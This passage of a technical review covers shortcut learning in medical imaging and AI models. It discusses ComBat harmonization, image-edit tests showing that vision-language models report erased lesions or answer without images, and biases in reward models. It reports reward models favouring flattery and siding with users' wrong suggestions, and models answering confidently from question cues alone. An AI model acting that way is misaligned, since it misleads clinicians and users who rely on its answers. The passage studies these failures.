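To test it, the researchers took patients scanned with similar settings, split them at random into three artificial batches and altered the feature values in some batches. The program picked the right variable in 92.9 percent of 17,500 trials with a batch effect, and wrongly made a correction in 0.8 percent of 3,500 trials without one. In nearly all of its misses, it made no correction. Most misses occurred when the effect was weak, but many of the effects in the real scans were about that weak.

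The researchers then applied several versions of ComBat to real data. They measured the remaining batch effect by checking whether each patient's nearest neighbours came from a representative mix of batches. The figures are average failure rates for that check, so lower is better:

| Correction | Lung CT, 422 patients | Breast MRI, 980 patients |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.276 | 0.680 |
| Manufacturer | 0.176 | 0.395 |
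| ParsiComBat's choice | 0.032 | 0.325 |
| Every usable setting | 0.021 | 0.265 |

For CT, the program selected the reconstruction kernel, and correcting for it alone worked almost as well as correcting for six settings. Each manufacturer has its own kernels, so grouping scans by kernel also separates the manufacturers. For MRI, the program selected slice thickness and manufacturer, but six of the eight settings still had a detectable effect after correction. No version of ComBat removed much of the effect of magnet strength. The program also depends on the settings recorded in the image files, and 98 of the 422 CT files did not record the kernel or tube voltage.

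### Harmonizing phantoms

In *Harmonizing CT scanner acquisition variability in an anthropomorphic phantom*, Mali, Mohammadian Rad and colleagues (2025) compared correcting features with correcting images. They used a phantom made by printing a patient's CT scan in iodine ink on sheets of paper. Its liver contains normal tissue, cysts, a metastasis and a hemangioma (a benign growth of blood vessels). One Siemens scanner supplied 30 scans in each of eight reconstructions, which differed in algorithm, kernel and slice thickness. They chose one reconstruction as the reference and tried to make the other seven match it.

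For the images, the researchers trained generative adversarial networks (GANs). One network alters an image to look like the reference version, while another scores how realistic the result is. They needed a separate GAN for each of the seven reconstructions. They also tried ComBat alone, and ComBat on features from the altered images:

| Method | Average CCC with the reference | Features with a CCC of at least 0.95 | AUC for tissue type |
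|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.92 | 68.6% | 0.79 |
| ComBat | 0.99 | 94.3% | 0.91 |
| GAN | 0.91 | 74.3% | 0.77 |
| GAN, then ComBat | 0.99 | 94.3% | 0.92 |

The GANs' images looked slightly blurred and did not help to classify the tissue. Adding them to ComBat made no significant difference either.

ComBat raised the AUC from 0.79 to 0.91, but the researchers ran it separately for each type of tissue. The correction therefore used the label that the classifier had to predict, as in the example with the patient's diagnosis. With real patients, the type of tissue would be unknown, so nobody would know which correction to apply. The experiment shows that ComBat can make reconstructions of known tissue agree, but the gain in AUC is poor evidence that it would help with a diagnosis.

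Even the gain in agreement depends on which scans one compares. Ibrahim and colleagues compared every pair among 13 scans of a phantom with ten layers of different materials, taken on machines from three manufacturers. Depending on the pair, 8 to 78 of 91 features had a CCC above 0.9 before ComBat, and 14 to 80 did afterward. The pair that agreed best before ComBat came from the same scanner model with nearly identical settings.

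The formula for the CCC shows why ComBat could not make more features reproducible. Once two sets of measurements have the same mean and spread, their CCC equals their ordinary correlation. If a feature's CCC is still well below 0.9 after a successful alignment, the scanners must produce different patterns of values across the materials, and a shift or rescaling applied equally to every material cannot correct that.

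Amirian, Bach and colleagues (2025) have since released a much larger collection for testing such methods, in *A Multi-Centric Anthropomorphic 3D CT Phantom-Based Benchmark Dataset for Harmonization*. They scanned a similar printed phantom on 13 scanners from four manufacturers at eight Swiss institutions. With five dose levels and repeated scans, this produced 1,378 image series. The features clearly cluster by manufacturer. But when the researchers trained a classifier to recognize the four tissue types and tested it on a scanner left out of training, it did well without any harmonization beyond a common voxel size:

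| Features | Accuracy, trained on 1 scanner | Accuracy, trained on 12 scanners |
|---|---|---|
| Radiomics | 0.920 | 0.986 |
| Small neural network | 0.949 | 0.998 |
| SwinUNETR, a larger pretrained network | 0.819 | 0.985 |

Training on more scanners removed most of the errors, which suggests that varied training data can remove much of the need for harmonization. But the test was easy, because the training and test scans show the same six regions of the same phantom and the classifier only had to recognize objects it had already seen. With 12 training scanners, at least one always came from the test scanner's manufacturer, and sometimes it was the same model. Amirian and colleagues also consider the task too simple and suggest adding more tissue types.

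### Harmonizing scans of patients

Gains are harder to find in patients. In *Pixels to Prognosis*, Mali, Salahuddin and colleagues (2025) predicted survival in 876 people with lung cancer from five European centres, with and without ComBat. They tested radiomic features as well as embeddings from a foundation model that received a cube of tissue around the tumour. The C-indices for the 272 test patients were:

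| Input | Without ComBat | With ComBat |
|---|---|---|
| Tumour texture | 0.674 | 0.690 |
| Lymph node texture | 0.555 | 0.621 |
| Embedding, 50-voxel cube | 0.659 | 0.672 |
| Embedding, 96-voxel cube | 0.511 | 0.430 |
| Clinical data and tumour texture | 0.754 | 0.755 |
| Clinical data and embedding, 50-voxel cube | 0.760 | 0.762 |
| Clinical data and embedding, 96-voxel cube | 0.751 | 0.566 |

The evidence is thin for the researchers' conclusion that harmonization improves survival prediction. The 95 percent interval for tumour texture with ComBat runs from 0.648 to 0.731, which easily includes the score without ComBat. When the model included clinical data, which alone gave 0.730, ComBat added at most 0.002 in these comparisons. With the 96-voxel cube, ComBat made the combined model much worse than clinical data alone. This didn't happen with the smaller or larger cubes, so the cause may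 be a fault in the fitting rather than a general effect of ComBat. All but six of the test patients came from centres that also supplied training data, so the study can't show whether ComBat helps at a new hospital.

Lozano-Montoya and colleagues did test at other centres. They trained models on the breast MRI scans to predict which tumours would disappear after chemotherapy, and fitted ComBat on the training patients only. In three outside groups of patients, the AUC was 0.65, 0.68 and 0.59 without harmonization, and 0.65, 0.69 and 0.61 with ParsiComBat. None of these differences was statistically significant, nor were those for predicting cancer stage and two-year survival from the lung scans. The researchers suggest this is because the models used only 3 to 11 radiomic features each, because the technical differences may have had little to do with the outcomes, and because a correction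 learned at the training centres can't remove differences specific to the outside ones.

In PET, harmonizing with a poorly chosen batch variable could remove real biological differences. *Impact of dose reduction and multi-parametric harmonization on multi-organ radiomics robustness* covers 550 patients scanned on two scanners with four tracers. Each tracer goes to different tissues, so when the researchers used the tracer as the batch, ComBat removed differences that came from the body, not the scanner. They treated that run as exploratory and recommend entering the tracer as a covariate or harmonizing each tracer's scans separately.

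ComBat also did not make features more stable when the researchers simulated lower doses. The median ICC across dose levels was 0.364 without ComBat and 0.253 to 0.265 with it, depending on the batch variable. The drop does not necessarily mean that ComBat added errors, because removing a constant difference between scanners can lower the ICC. In the earlier example of the pooled cohort, the ICC would fall from 0.9 to 0.8. The researchers gave ComBat no information about dose, and it can't undo random noise in a single scan.

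### Aligned features can still reveal the site

ComBat adjusts features one at a time, so it doesn't correct differences in how they correlate. Suppose two features are jointly normal, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 at both hospitals, but their correlation is 0.8 at hospital A and −0.8 at hospital B. Neither feature alone helps identify the hospital, so ComBat has nothing to correct. But guessing A when the two features have the same sign, and B otherwise, is right about 80 percent of the time. This is probably one reason a random forest could still identify the scanner almost perfectly after ComBat in the liver study.

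Better agreement between scanners also may not improve a model's predictions. Without covariates, ComBat changes a feature in the same way for every patient at a site, by subtracting one number and dividing by another. The patients at that site stay in the same order, so the feature's AUC within the site can't change. ComBat can still change how patients from different sites compare, and therefore what a model learns from pooled data and whether one cut-off works at every site. If the scanner effect had little influence on the model, harmonization can make the features agree much better while leaving the predictions much the same.

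### Training a network to ignore the site

When the features come from a neural network, researchers can change how it learns them. In adversarial training, two classifiers share one embedding. One predicts the disease and the other predicts the site, or whatever else might serve as a shortcut. Training adjusts the network that produces the embedding to minimize

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{disease}} - \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{site}}$$

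where each $\mathcal{L}$ is the error of one classifier and $\lambda$ sets the importance of hiding the site. At the same time, the site classifier keeps learning to predict the site as well as it can. The network can therefore increase that classifier's error only by removing the information it uses.

Disentanglement instead splits the embedding into two parts. The model is trained to predict the disease from one part and the shortcut from the other, with a penalty on statistical dependence between them. The embedding can still encode the shortcut, but at test time the disease prediction uses only the disease part.

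Müller and Berens (2026) compared these methods with simple rebalancing in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*. In one of their tasks, a network had to detect fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays, and the shortcut was the patient's sex. They chose the training images so that sex and disease matched in 95 percent of cases, then tested the network on images in which the pattern was reversed. Rebalancing means showing the network the rare combinations more often. The last column gives the accuracy with which a classifier could still predict sex from the disease part of the embedding, where 50 percent is guessing:

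| Training method | AUC, pattern reversed | Sex still predictable |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.46 | 85% |
| Rebalancing | 0.84 | 67% |
| Adversarial | 0.64 | 69% |
| Distance correlation penalty | 0.49 | 76% |
| Distance correlation penalty and rebalancing | 0.85 | 54% |
| Mutual information penalty | 0.85 | 52% |

Distance correlation and mutual information measure dependence, including nonlinear relationships. The mutual information penalty worked without rebalancing, but it requires training an extra network to estimate the dependence. Rebalancing did nearly as well as the best methods, although it left more information about sex in the embedding. Rebalancing makes the shortcut less useful for predicting the disease, while the other methods are meant to make it harder to detect.

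In a second task, the network had to find drusen (deposits under the retina) in eye scans, and the shortcut was an artificial filter that imitated a difference in how the images were acquired. After training with one combination of rebalancing and a third kind of penalty, the filter was 96 percent predictable by a probe, up from 84 percent after standard training. But the network's AUC with the pattern reversed was also higher, at 0.93 instead of 0.74. The network encoded the shortcut more clearly but relied on it less, so ranking the two training methods by the probe alone would have put them in the wrong order.

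None of the shortcuts was a real scanner, which may differ from others in many ways at once. These methods also need a label for the shortcut during training, and they can't solve the problem in the last row of the disease table. If every patient at one hospital has the disease and nobody at the other does, there are no rare combinations to show the model more often, and hiding the hospital would also hide the disease.

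### Learning from the same tissue on several scanners

Imaging the same tissue on every scanner avoids this problem, because any difference between the images must come from the way they were made. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) applies the idea to seven pathology foundation models. Its training data come from a public set of slides with 46 types of human tissue, which a laboratory stained in 13 ways and digitized on seven scanners. That makes 91 versions of each of 16,278 small patches. (Slides with different stains come from neighbouring slices of tissue, so those patches match only approximately.)

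At each step, the network receives the same 900 patches in two versions. For each patch in one version, it has to pick out the matching patch in the other. In simplified form, the loss for patch $i$ is

$$-\log \frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_{j} \exp(s_{ij}/\tau)}$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the similarity between the embedding of patch $i$ in one version and patch $j$ in the other, and $\tau$ is a constant that controls how much the closest wrong matches count. All 900 candidates share the same scanner and stain, so recognizing those can't help to find the match. The network has to use the tissue. The researchers trained small added components amounting to less than 5 percent of each model's size, and kept two scanners and three stains out of training.

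The robustness index from the PathoROB benchmark rose for every model. The weakest, Phikon-v2, went from 0.470 to 0.836, and the strongest, Virchow2, from 0.861 to 0.909. These gains are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers used the same index, but none of the other benchmarks, to decide when to stop training. On 38 slide classification tasks, the average AUC rose by 0.009 to 0.038, depending on the model. Predictions of gene activity also improved slightly on average, but calibration got worse for four of the seven models.

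The fine-tuned models also did worse at classifying slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas in 20 of 21 comparisons, by an average of 5 percentage points. The code for a slide's source identifies both one institution and one type of cancer, so a model that recognizes the source can infer the type of cancer. The lower scores could mean that fine-tuning removed this shortcut or that it removed useful information about the tissue, and the researchers say their experiments can't distinguish the two. Testing the original and fine-tuned models on the same cancers from hospitals outside the collection would help. If the fine-tuned models did at least as well as the originals there, the lost points probably came from recognizing the source.

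## Editing images to test what vision-language models use

A vision-language model takes an image and a written question and answers in words. A doctor might show it a chest X-ray and ask whether there is fluid around the lungs. The model can use a shortcut that doesn't depend on the image. For example, it may have learned that the answer is usually yes when a question names a finding.

A model can answer a question about an unaltered image correctly from the question alone, so a correct answer doesn't show that the model used the image. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) tested eight systems on 2,548 yes-or-no questions. In one block of 452 questions, the finding asked about was always present, so answering yes every time would have scored 100 percent. A language model that received only the questions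 got 91.8 percent right.

Testers therefore keep the question fixed and change the image. As with shuffling the voxels of a tumour, the answer should change when the evidence for it disappears. The tests run from crude to precise:

| Change to the image | What stays the same | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Remove it or show a blank | The question | The score depends on the model's default answer |
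| Swap in another image | The question, usually the type of image | Much else changes besides the finding |
| Cover the region with the finding | The question, the rest of the image | A black box looks unnatural, and signs outside it remain |
| Erase only the finding | The question, the rest of the image | Traces of the finding or the edit may remain |

### Removing the image

Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, removed the images from multiple-choice cases published by two medical journals. GPT-5's score fell from 80.9 to 67.6 percent on cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and from 86.6 to 82.9 percent on those from *JAMA*. High scores without images are not necessarily a problem, since a good written description may be enough for a diagnosis. The researchers then picked 175 questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. Four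 models still got 33.7 to 37.7 percent right, when guessing would give 20 percent. GPT-4o, an older model, scored 3.4 percent because it mostly refused to answer, which is the better behaviour when the image is missing.

Some of the clues came from the answer options. When Gu and colleagues replaced all four wrong options with irrelevant ones, GPT-5's score without the image fell to 20 percent, although the question should have become easier. The model may have seen the published questions in training. In *Polish Medical Visual Question Answering*, Pokrywka, Grzybowski and colleagues (2026) found that models beat chance on specialist exams even when they received only the answer options.

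Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) found in *Mirage* that four leading models kept on average 70 to 80 percent of their accuracy on six benchmarks without any images. They also trained a small text-only model on the questions from a chest X-ray benchmark, and on held-out questions it beat the radiologists and every leading model they tested. GPT-5.1 generally scored lower when it was told that the image was missing and asked to guess, so testers who disclose the missing image may underestimate how well models can score without it.

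As a remedy, Asadi and colleagues deleted every question that at least one of three models had answered correctly without the image. This removed 74 to 77 percent of the questions in three benchmarks, but luck accounts for much of this. With five options, three models guessing independently would get at least one correct answer on 1 − 0.8³, or 49 percent, of the questions. The scores on the remaining questions are also hard to interpret. GPT-5.1 fell from 61.5 to 15.4 percent on a microscopy benchmark, which is below chance. The filter had deleted every question that the model had answered correctly without the image, so a model that ignored the image and repeated those answers would score zero.

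Removing the X-ray has a more basic weakness, because a model's accuracy without it can be useless for judging how the model reads a real one. Lotfinia and colleagues replaced X-rays with random noise or a photograph of a cat. Whenever the three vision-language models that normally used the image answered a question about a finding, they answered no, so their accuracy equalled the share of answered questions whose correct answer was no.

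How firmly a model sticks to an answer does not show whether it was given the real image. *Conviction Without Evidence* (2026) tested a model on 60 questions from an Italian medical exam, with either the real image or a blank one, and then pressed it to change its answers. After false claims that others disagreed, the model changed 94 percent of the answers given with the image and 98 percent of those given without it. After vague expressions of doubt, it was, if anything, less likely to change the answers given without the image. The model pointed out the blank image on 35 of the 60 questions but declined to answer only four to six.

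Text can also override an image that is present. *Multimodal Foundation Models Exploit Text to Make Medical Image Predictions* (Buckley, 2023) found that even mild hints at a wrong diagnosis made models fail on cases they had solved from the image alone.

### Swapping the image

Lotfinia and colleagues replaced each X-ray with one from another patient. In one version the new patient had the same status for the finding in question, and in the other the opposite status. A model that uses the relevant evidence should keep its answer in the first case and change it in the second. Among answers that were originally correct, the shares that changed were:

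| Model | Same status | Opposite status | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 22.3% | 53.6% | 30.9 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 23.9% | 53.5% | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 25.7% | 48.4% | 22.7 |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 13.6% | 15.0% | 1.4 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0% | 0% | 0 |

(The first row does not subtract exactly because the model declined some questions.) LLaVA-Med answered yes to everything. Mistral's answers changed, but hardly more often when the finding changed than when it stayed the same. Even the three models that clearly used the image kept about half of their correct answers when the new X-ray made the opposite answer correct.

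Ordinary accuracy hid much of this. Over all 2,548 questions, the language model that received no images scored 55.3 percent, ahead of LLaVA-Med at 47.9 and Mistral at 46.6. But on questions that needed the image, the best vision-language model beat the text-only model by 10.4 points in balanced accuracy.

Gu and colleagues ran a smaller image-swap test on 40 questions, choosing each new image to make one of the wrong options correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3 to 51.7 percent and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8 to 47.5. The researchers interpret this as a sign of brittle associations between images and answers, though they acknowledge that the new images may have been harder. A model that ignored the image would give the same answer both times and be right at most once, so its two scores could not add up to more than 100 percent. GPT-5's add up to 135, so it must have changed its answer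 to match the new image on at least 35 percent of the questions.

This problem seems especially common with medical questions. In *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?*, Zafar, Murali and colleagues (2026) replaced each image with a similar one that had a different recorded answer. Four models' scores fell by at most 6.5 points on medical benchmarks, but by 48 to 61 points on general ones. However, the recorded answer seems to belong to the new image's own question, so some swaps may not have changed the correct answer to the original question.

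General-purpose models also fail on everyday pictures that contradict common knowledge. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (Sun, Tu and colleagues, 2026) paired ordinary images with altered ones, such as an animal with an unusual number of wings. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 78.3 percent on the originals to 46.7 percent on the altered versions, and Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 70.7 to 46.6 percent. The prompts stated what is normally true before asking the question, so these figures are close to a worst case. Cropping or enlarging the relevant part of the image improved accuracy for these two models, but made little difference or lowered it for several open models.

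### Covering the finding

Swapping an X-ray changes the patient's build, other illnesses and medical devices along with the finding. For the 452 questions with a region marked by a radiologist, Lotfinia and colleagues instead put a black box over that region. This changed 17.5 to 33.5 percent of the correct answers of the three models that used the image. Some of those changes could be a reaction to the box itself, so the researchers also covered an area of the same size elsewhere, usually the mirror position on the other side of the chest. That changed 9.6 to 15.3 percent. (*Evidence-RL* (2026) uses a similar comparison between relevant and irrelevant regions to train models on general images.)

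The models' low figures look less damning when compared with the radiologists' results. With the marked region covered, the models changed 20.5 to 27.7 percent of the answers that had been correct, while one radiologist changed 38.4 percent and another 13.3 percent on the same images. The radiologists were told to judge from the rest of the image if the covering box hid what they needed, and one of them considered only half of the marked regions accurate. An unchanged answer can therefore come from evidence outside the box.

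### Erasing only the lesion

Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026), in *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, used an inpainting program to remove lesions that experts had outlined, filling in each area so that the image still looked natural. Their 507 cases came from colonoscopy, chest X-ray, breast ultrasound, MRI and CT. Of these, 219 had an outlined lesion and 288 had no lesion.

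For each erased image they also made a matched control edit, in which the same program filled an area of the same shape elsewhere and left the lesion untouched. The model answered the same yes-or-no question about every version. Gurram and colleagues call the lesion "denied" if the model answers "absent" or refers the case without deciding, and define the evidence sensitivity gap as

$$\text{ESG} = \Pr(\text{denied} \mid \text{erased}) - \Pr(\text{denied} \mid \text{control edit}).$$

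If a model outputs "absent" for 50 percent of the erased images and 12 percent of the control edits, its ESG is 0.50 − 0.12 = 0.38. A perfect model scores 1. A model that always outputs "present" scores 0 − 0 = 0, and one that always outputs "absent" scores 1 − 1 = 0. A model that outputs "absent" whenever it detects editing also scores 0, because both versions are edited.

The researchers ran nine commercial models in the four weeks to 26 November 2026:

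| Model | Correct on lesion images | Finding reported after erasure | Finding reported on lesion-free images | ESG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.4% | 41.1% | 9.0% | 0.470 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 87.0% | 48.4% | 16.7% | 0.402 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 51.6% | 26.7% | 0.384 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 82.9% | 51.6% | 25.7% | 0.342 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.6% | 52.1% | 23.3% | 0.342 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86.3% | 53.9% | 23.6% | 0.329 |
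| GPT-6.1 Sol | 88.8% | 58.9% | 30.9% | 0.324 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.6% | 58.9% | 27.8% | 0.306 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 86.8% | 61.6% | 27.8% | 0.269 |

Accuracy on lesion images differs by less than 6 points across the nine models, but the rate of reporting erased lesions differs by about 20 points. GPT-6.1 Sol has the highest accuracy and one of the highest rates of reporting erased lesions. For the three models tested further, a cautionary prompt, worked examples and more reasoning did not solve the problem.

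When the researchers replaced 183 of the images with plain grey, all nine models returned requests for a better image and none reported a finding. The models in *Mirage* behaved very differently, perhaps because the questions here had no written case description and the instructions allowed such a request. The nine models' answers depend on having an image of the right kind, but often not on the lesion, so a tester who only removed the image would have wrongly concluded that all nine use it properly.

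### Was the lesion really gone?

Erasing a lesion can leave part of it behind, or leave signs of it outside the outline. For example, a brain tumour pushes nearby structures aside, and a breast mass can cast a shadow on ultrasound. The control edit can't correct for this, because it leaves the whole lesion in place. A model that detects the remaining signs and outputs "present" gets a lower ESG than one that misses them.

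Gurram and colleagues therefore had a radiologist and a gastroenterologist read a sample without labels. Of 36 erased images, the specialists accepted 20 as free of the finding and still saw it in 16. The study's standard for clean erasures required that they see it in none, so the erasures clearly failed. The nine models reported the finding 64.6 percent of the time on the 16 rejected images, and some of those answers were probably right. But they still reported it 43.3 percent of the time on the 20 accepted images (95 percent interval, 31.7 to 56.1).

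Evidence left in the erased images therefore explains some of the models' continued reports of findings, but probably not most of them. The sample is small, only one specialist judged each type of image, and the gastroenterologist is one of the paper's authors. An earlier round with two trainee doctors gave a weaker result. On the ten erased images in which neither trainee saw a finding, the models still reported one 26 percent of the time (interval 10 to 42 percent).

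Studies outside medicine handle leftover traces in other ways. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) excludes scenes where an erased car's red taillight glare is still visible. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026) repeats its object removals with a second, very different inpainting program to check that the results don't depend on the first. Gurram and colleagues also remade some of their edits with other programs.

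Context can also be legitimate evidence, as the radiologists with the covered X-rays demonstrated, but whether it justifies answering yes depends on the question. The surroundings may help a doctor judge whether a patient is likely to have polyps, but they don't justify reporting a polyp in a frame that doesn't show one. *SpurLens* (2025) found the same mistake with everyday objects, where a bird feeder leads a model to report a bird that isn't there.

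In colonoscopy images with the polyp erased, the nine models still reported an abnormality 52.4 percent of the time when asked about any abnormality, and a polyp 26.9 percent of the time when asked about a polyp. The lower figure is fairer because an image may still show another abnormality after its polyp is erased, but that figure comes from only 24 polyps. Gurram and colleagues found similar errors in unedited video. They used 103 pairs of frames, one with a polyp and one without, with each pair taken from a single patient's colonoscopy. On the polyp-free frames, three of the commercial models neither answered "absent" nor referred the case 21 to 32 percent of the time. The errors are therefore unlikely to be just a product of the editing.

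### Training on edited images

One possible remedy is to train models on such changes. Zafar and colleagues rewarded a model for correct answers and added a bonus if its answer changed when they swapped the image. Its accuracy on four medical benchmarks rose from 56.5 to 63.3 percent. But the model became less sensitive to a change it had not trained on. When they cut the images into patches and shuffled them, it kept its answer 69.8 percent of the time, up from 51.8 percent before training.

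Gurram and colleagues trained a small open model on original, erased, control-edited and lesion-free images. In the main test, the resulting model, MedScope-4B, reported only 9.6 percent of the erased lesions and was still correct on 84.9 percent of lesion images. Its ESG was 0.758. An early version trained with erasures but no control edits missed 43.2 percent of intact lesions after an unfamiliar program made a control edit, compared with 16.0 percent once the training included control edits.

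The improvement was less impressive on new data. On four datasets not used during development, MedScope-4B reported a lesion in only 8.3 percent of the images where one had been erased, but it was correct on only 47.6 percent of images with lesions, against 74.1 percent for Gemini 4 Argon. It also missed all 100 collapsed lungs in another set of X-rays. Few of its training questions had mentioned that condition, and the answer to 80 percent of those in the first stage was "absent", so the model may have learned a new shortcut from the question.

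On the 103 unedited colonoscopy pairs, the researchers computed a natural ESG, the share of polyp-free frames denied minus the share of polyp frames denied. MedScope-4B scored 0.243, exactly the same as before training. To find out what would help, they compared early versions trained on different images:

| Training images | ESG on erased lesions | Natural ESG on unedited pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Neither edited images nor unedited pairs | 0.279 | 0.214 |
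| Edited images | 0.741 | 0.223 |
| Unedited pairs | 0.260 | 0.563 |
| Both | 0.744 | 0.505 |

The first two figures for erased lesions are averages over three training runs. Each kind of training improved only the matching test. A high ESG is therefore poor evidence that a model will find lesions better in ordinary images, at least if the model was trained on similar edits. The researchers suggest that training on erased images may teach a model not to base its answers on familiar surroundings, but gives it no new examples of what a lesion looks like.

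Adding unedited colonoscopy frames and chest X-rays to the full training produced a second model, MedScope-4B-N. At a hospital that supplied no training data, its natural ESG was 0.612, compared with 0.422 for MedScope-4B and 0.526 for Gemini 4 Argon, though chance could explain its lead over Gemini. But the extra training also raised the share of erased lesions the model reported on the four new datasets from 8.3 to 22.0 percent. Unedited pairs from the same patient better test how a model will behave in a clinic, but they require a dataset with the finding marked frame by frame, which few kinds of medical image have.

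## Finding unlisted shortcuts in language models, reward models and probes

The header of a scan file usually records the scanner, the reconstruction kernel and the slice thickness, so a tester can list the likely shortcuts before training a model. Sentences don't come with such a record. Most developers of language models also don't disclose their training text, so outsiders can't count how often each source occurs with each kind of answer.

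Several properties of a text can act as shortcuts, as the hospital can in radiomics. One website may supply most of the examples of a task, or one annotator may write most of the examples that have a particular answer. A dataset may use the same template for all its questions. People who compare two answers may prefer the longer one, or the one in a familiar style. A program can measure length and recognize many templates from the text alone, but it usually can't identify the source or the annotator.

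### Sentence patterns tied to a subject

In *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025), Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues studied syntactic templates, which are recurring sequences of parts of speech. For example, "Where is Paris located?" follows the template adverb, verb, name, verb. If this template appears in a model's training data mainly in questions about countries, the template alone may lead the model to name a country. One model answered "France" even to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which follows the same template but makes no sense.

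To isolate the effect, the researchers took facts from Wikipedia, such as which country a place is in or which genre a work belongs to. They gave each type of fact its own sentence pattern, with neutral wording along the lines of "X has an association with Y". They then fine-tuned three sizes of OLMo 2, an open language model, on 21,606 examples and tested how often it completed the facts correctly. In each cell below, the first figure is the accuracy with the pattern that belonged to that type of fact in training. The second is the accuracy with a pattern from another type, for example a country fact in the genre pattern:

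| Version of the sentence | 1 billion parameters | 7 billion | 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training wording | 0.93 → 0.42 | 0.92 → 0.51 | 0.94 → 0.40 |
| Synonyms | 0.91 → 0.40 | 0.91 → 0.43 | 0.93 → 0.42 |
| Antonyms | 0.90 → 0.41 | 0.90 → 0.49 | 0.93 → 0.56 |
| Random words, same parts of speech | 0.24 → 0.25 | 0.22 → 0.27 | 0.13 → 0.24 |
| Paraphrase in a different pattern | 0.53 → 0.44 | 0.75 → 0.63 | 0.84 → 0.50 |

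Using another type's pattern roughly halved accuracy, and larger models did no better. Antonyms barely reduced accuracy as long as the pattern was the familiar one, so the meaning of the connecting words hardly mattered.

By the paper's criteria, a model that relies on the pattern should score high with both antonyms and random words, but accuracy with random words was at most 24 percent. The sequence of parts of speech was therefore not enough by itself, and the nonsense question about Paris is not typical. The pattern and the type of fact also matched perfectly in training, as when every patient at one hospital has the disease. Because the wording was neutral, the pattern was the main clue to which fact was needed. The experiment shows that a model can learn such a link, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary training produces one.

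Shaib and colleagues then tested existing models on FlanV2, a public training collection that puts examples into fixed templates. They tried each example in every template. If the model answered correctly, they counted that template as in-domain for the example, and otherwise as cross-domain. Then they replaced words with synonyms and compared the two groups:

| Model | Judging the sentiment of tweets | Judging whether one sentence follows from another |
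|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.85 → 0.48 | 0.61 → 0.46 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.00 → 0.44 | 0.53 → 0.22 |
| GPT-4o | 0.69 → 0.36 | 0.44 → 0.21 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.33 → 0.33 | 0.84 → 0.81 |

These drops are weaker evidence than they look, because the sorting step can produce them by itself. Suppose a model gets the easy half of the prompts right 90 percent of the time and the hard half 30 percent of the time, whatever the template. Three quarters of the prompts it answers correctly are easy, so it gets 75 percent of their reworded versions right. Only an eighth of the prompts it answers wrongly are easy, so it gets 37.5 percent of their reworded versions right. The difference is a drop of 0.375 without any shortcut, about the same as OLMo's on tweets. Assigning templates to tasks based on what the training data contain, as in the first experiment, would avoid this problem.

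OLMo is also the only one of the four models known to have trained on these tasks, and the researchers call their results for GPT-4o and Llama speculative. They didn't test any reasoning models.

### Reward models

A reward model scores a language model's answers during training, in place of a human judge. Developers train it on pairs of answers where people preferred one to the other, so any property that tends to accompany the preferred answer can become a shortcut. Testers can check for such shortcuts with a counterfactual edit, a method also used in imaging, by changing one property of an answer while keeping its content the same.

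Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, did this with five reward models. For school mathematics questions, they paired a wrong answer (about 184 words) with a correct one (about 171 words), then with a padded version of the correct one (about 477 words). Padding should not change how often a model chooses the correct answer. An older model did no better than chance with the short version but usually chose the correct answer when it was padded. Several newer models chose the correct answer less often when it was padded. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

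Starting a correct answer with "I'm not entirely sure" reduced accuracy by an average of 22.6 percent. Moving the correct option to another position changed the results by 2 to 28 percent. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models chose it on 24 to 63 percent of the questions they otherwise got right.

The closest thing to a site label in this study is the language model that a text resembles. For each text, the researchers calculated

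$$\Delta s_m = s_m - \text{median of } s_p \text{ over the other models } p$$

where $s_m$ is the log-probability per byte that language model $m$ assigns to the text. A high value means that the text is more typical of $m$ than of the other nine models in the comparison. The rank correlation between this value and the reward averaged only about 0.1 in size, but for individual language models it reached 0.2 to 0.4. Squaring those gives 4 to 16 percent of the variation in reward ranks. This is a correlation and not an edit, so some of it could come from real differences in quality.

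To correct a bias, Fein and colleagues deleted its direction from the reward model's embedding, much as Rahbar deleted site directions from brain scans. For the older model, this lowered the rank correlation between reward and length from 0.61 to 0.07, while average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, fell only from 70.1 to 69.3 percent. The method failed for the bias toward agreeing with the user, because it could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with correct ones or causing other harm.

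Successfully correcting one bias can make another worse. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting for length can redirect training toward cues that correlate with length, most likely flattery and expressed confidence. A tester should therefore repeat every edit after a correction. Style is a particular concern because *SteerRM* (2026) reports that many reward models score close to chance on the hardest part of RM-Bench, a benchmark that controls for style.

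### AI judges

An AI judge is a language model that reads two answers and decides which is better. It may give a different verdict when it reads exactly the same prompt again, so a tester needs the equivalent of a test-retest study before blaming any cue. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, sent every original prompt twice and calculated

$$\text{excess} = \text{share of verdicts changed by the cue} - \text{share changed by repetition}.$$

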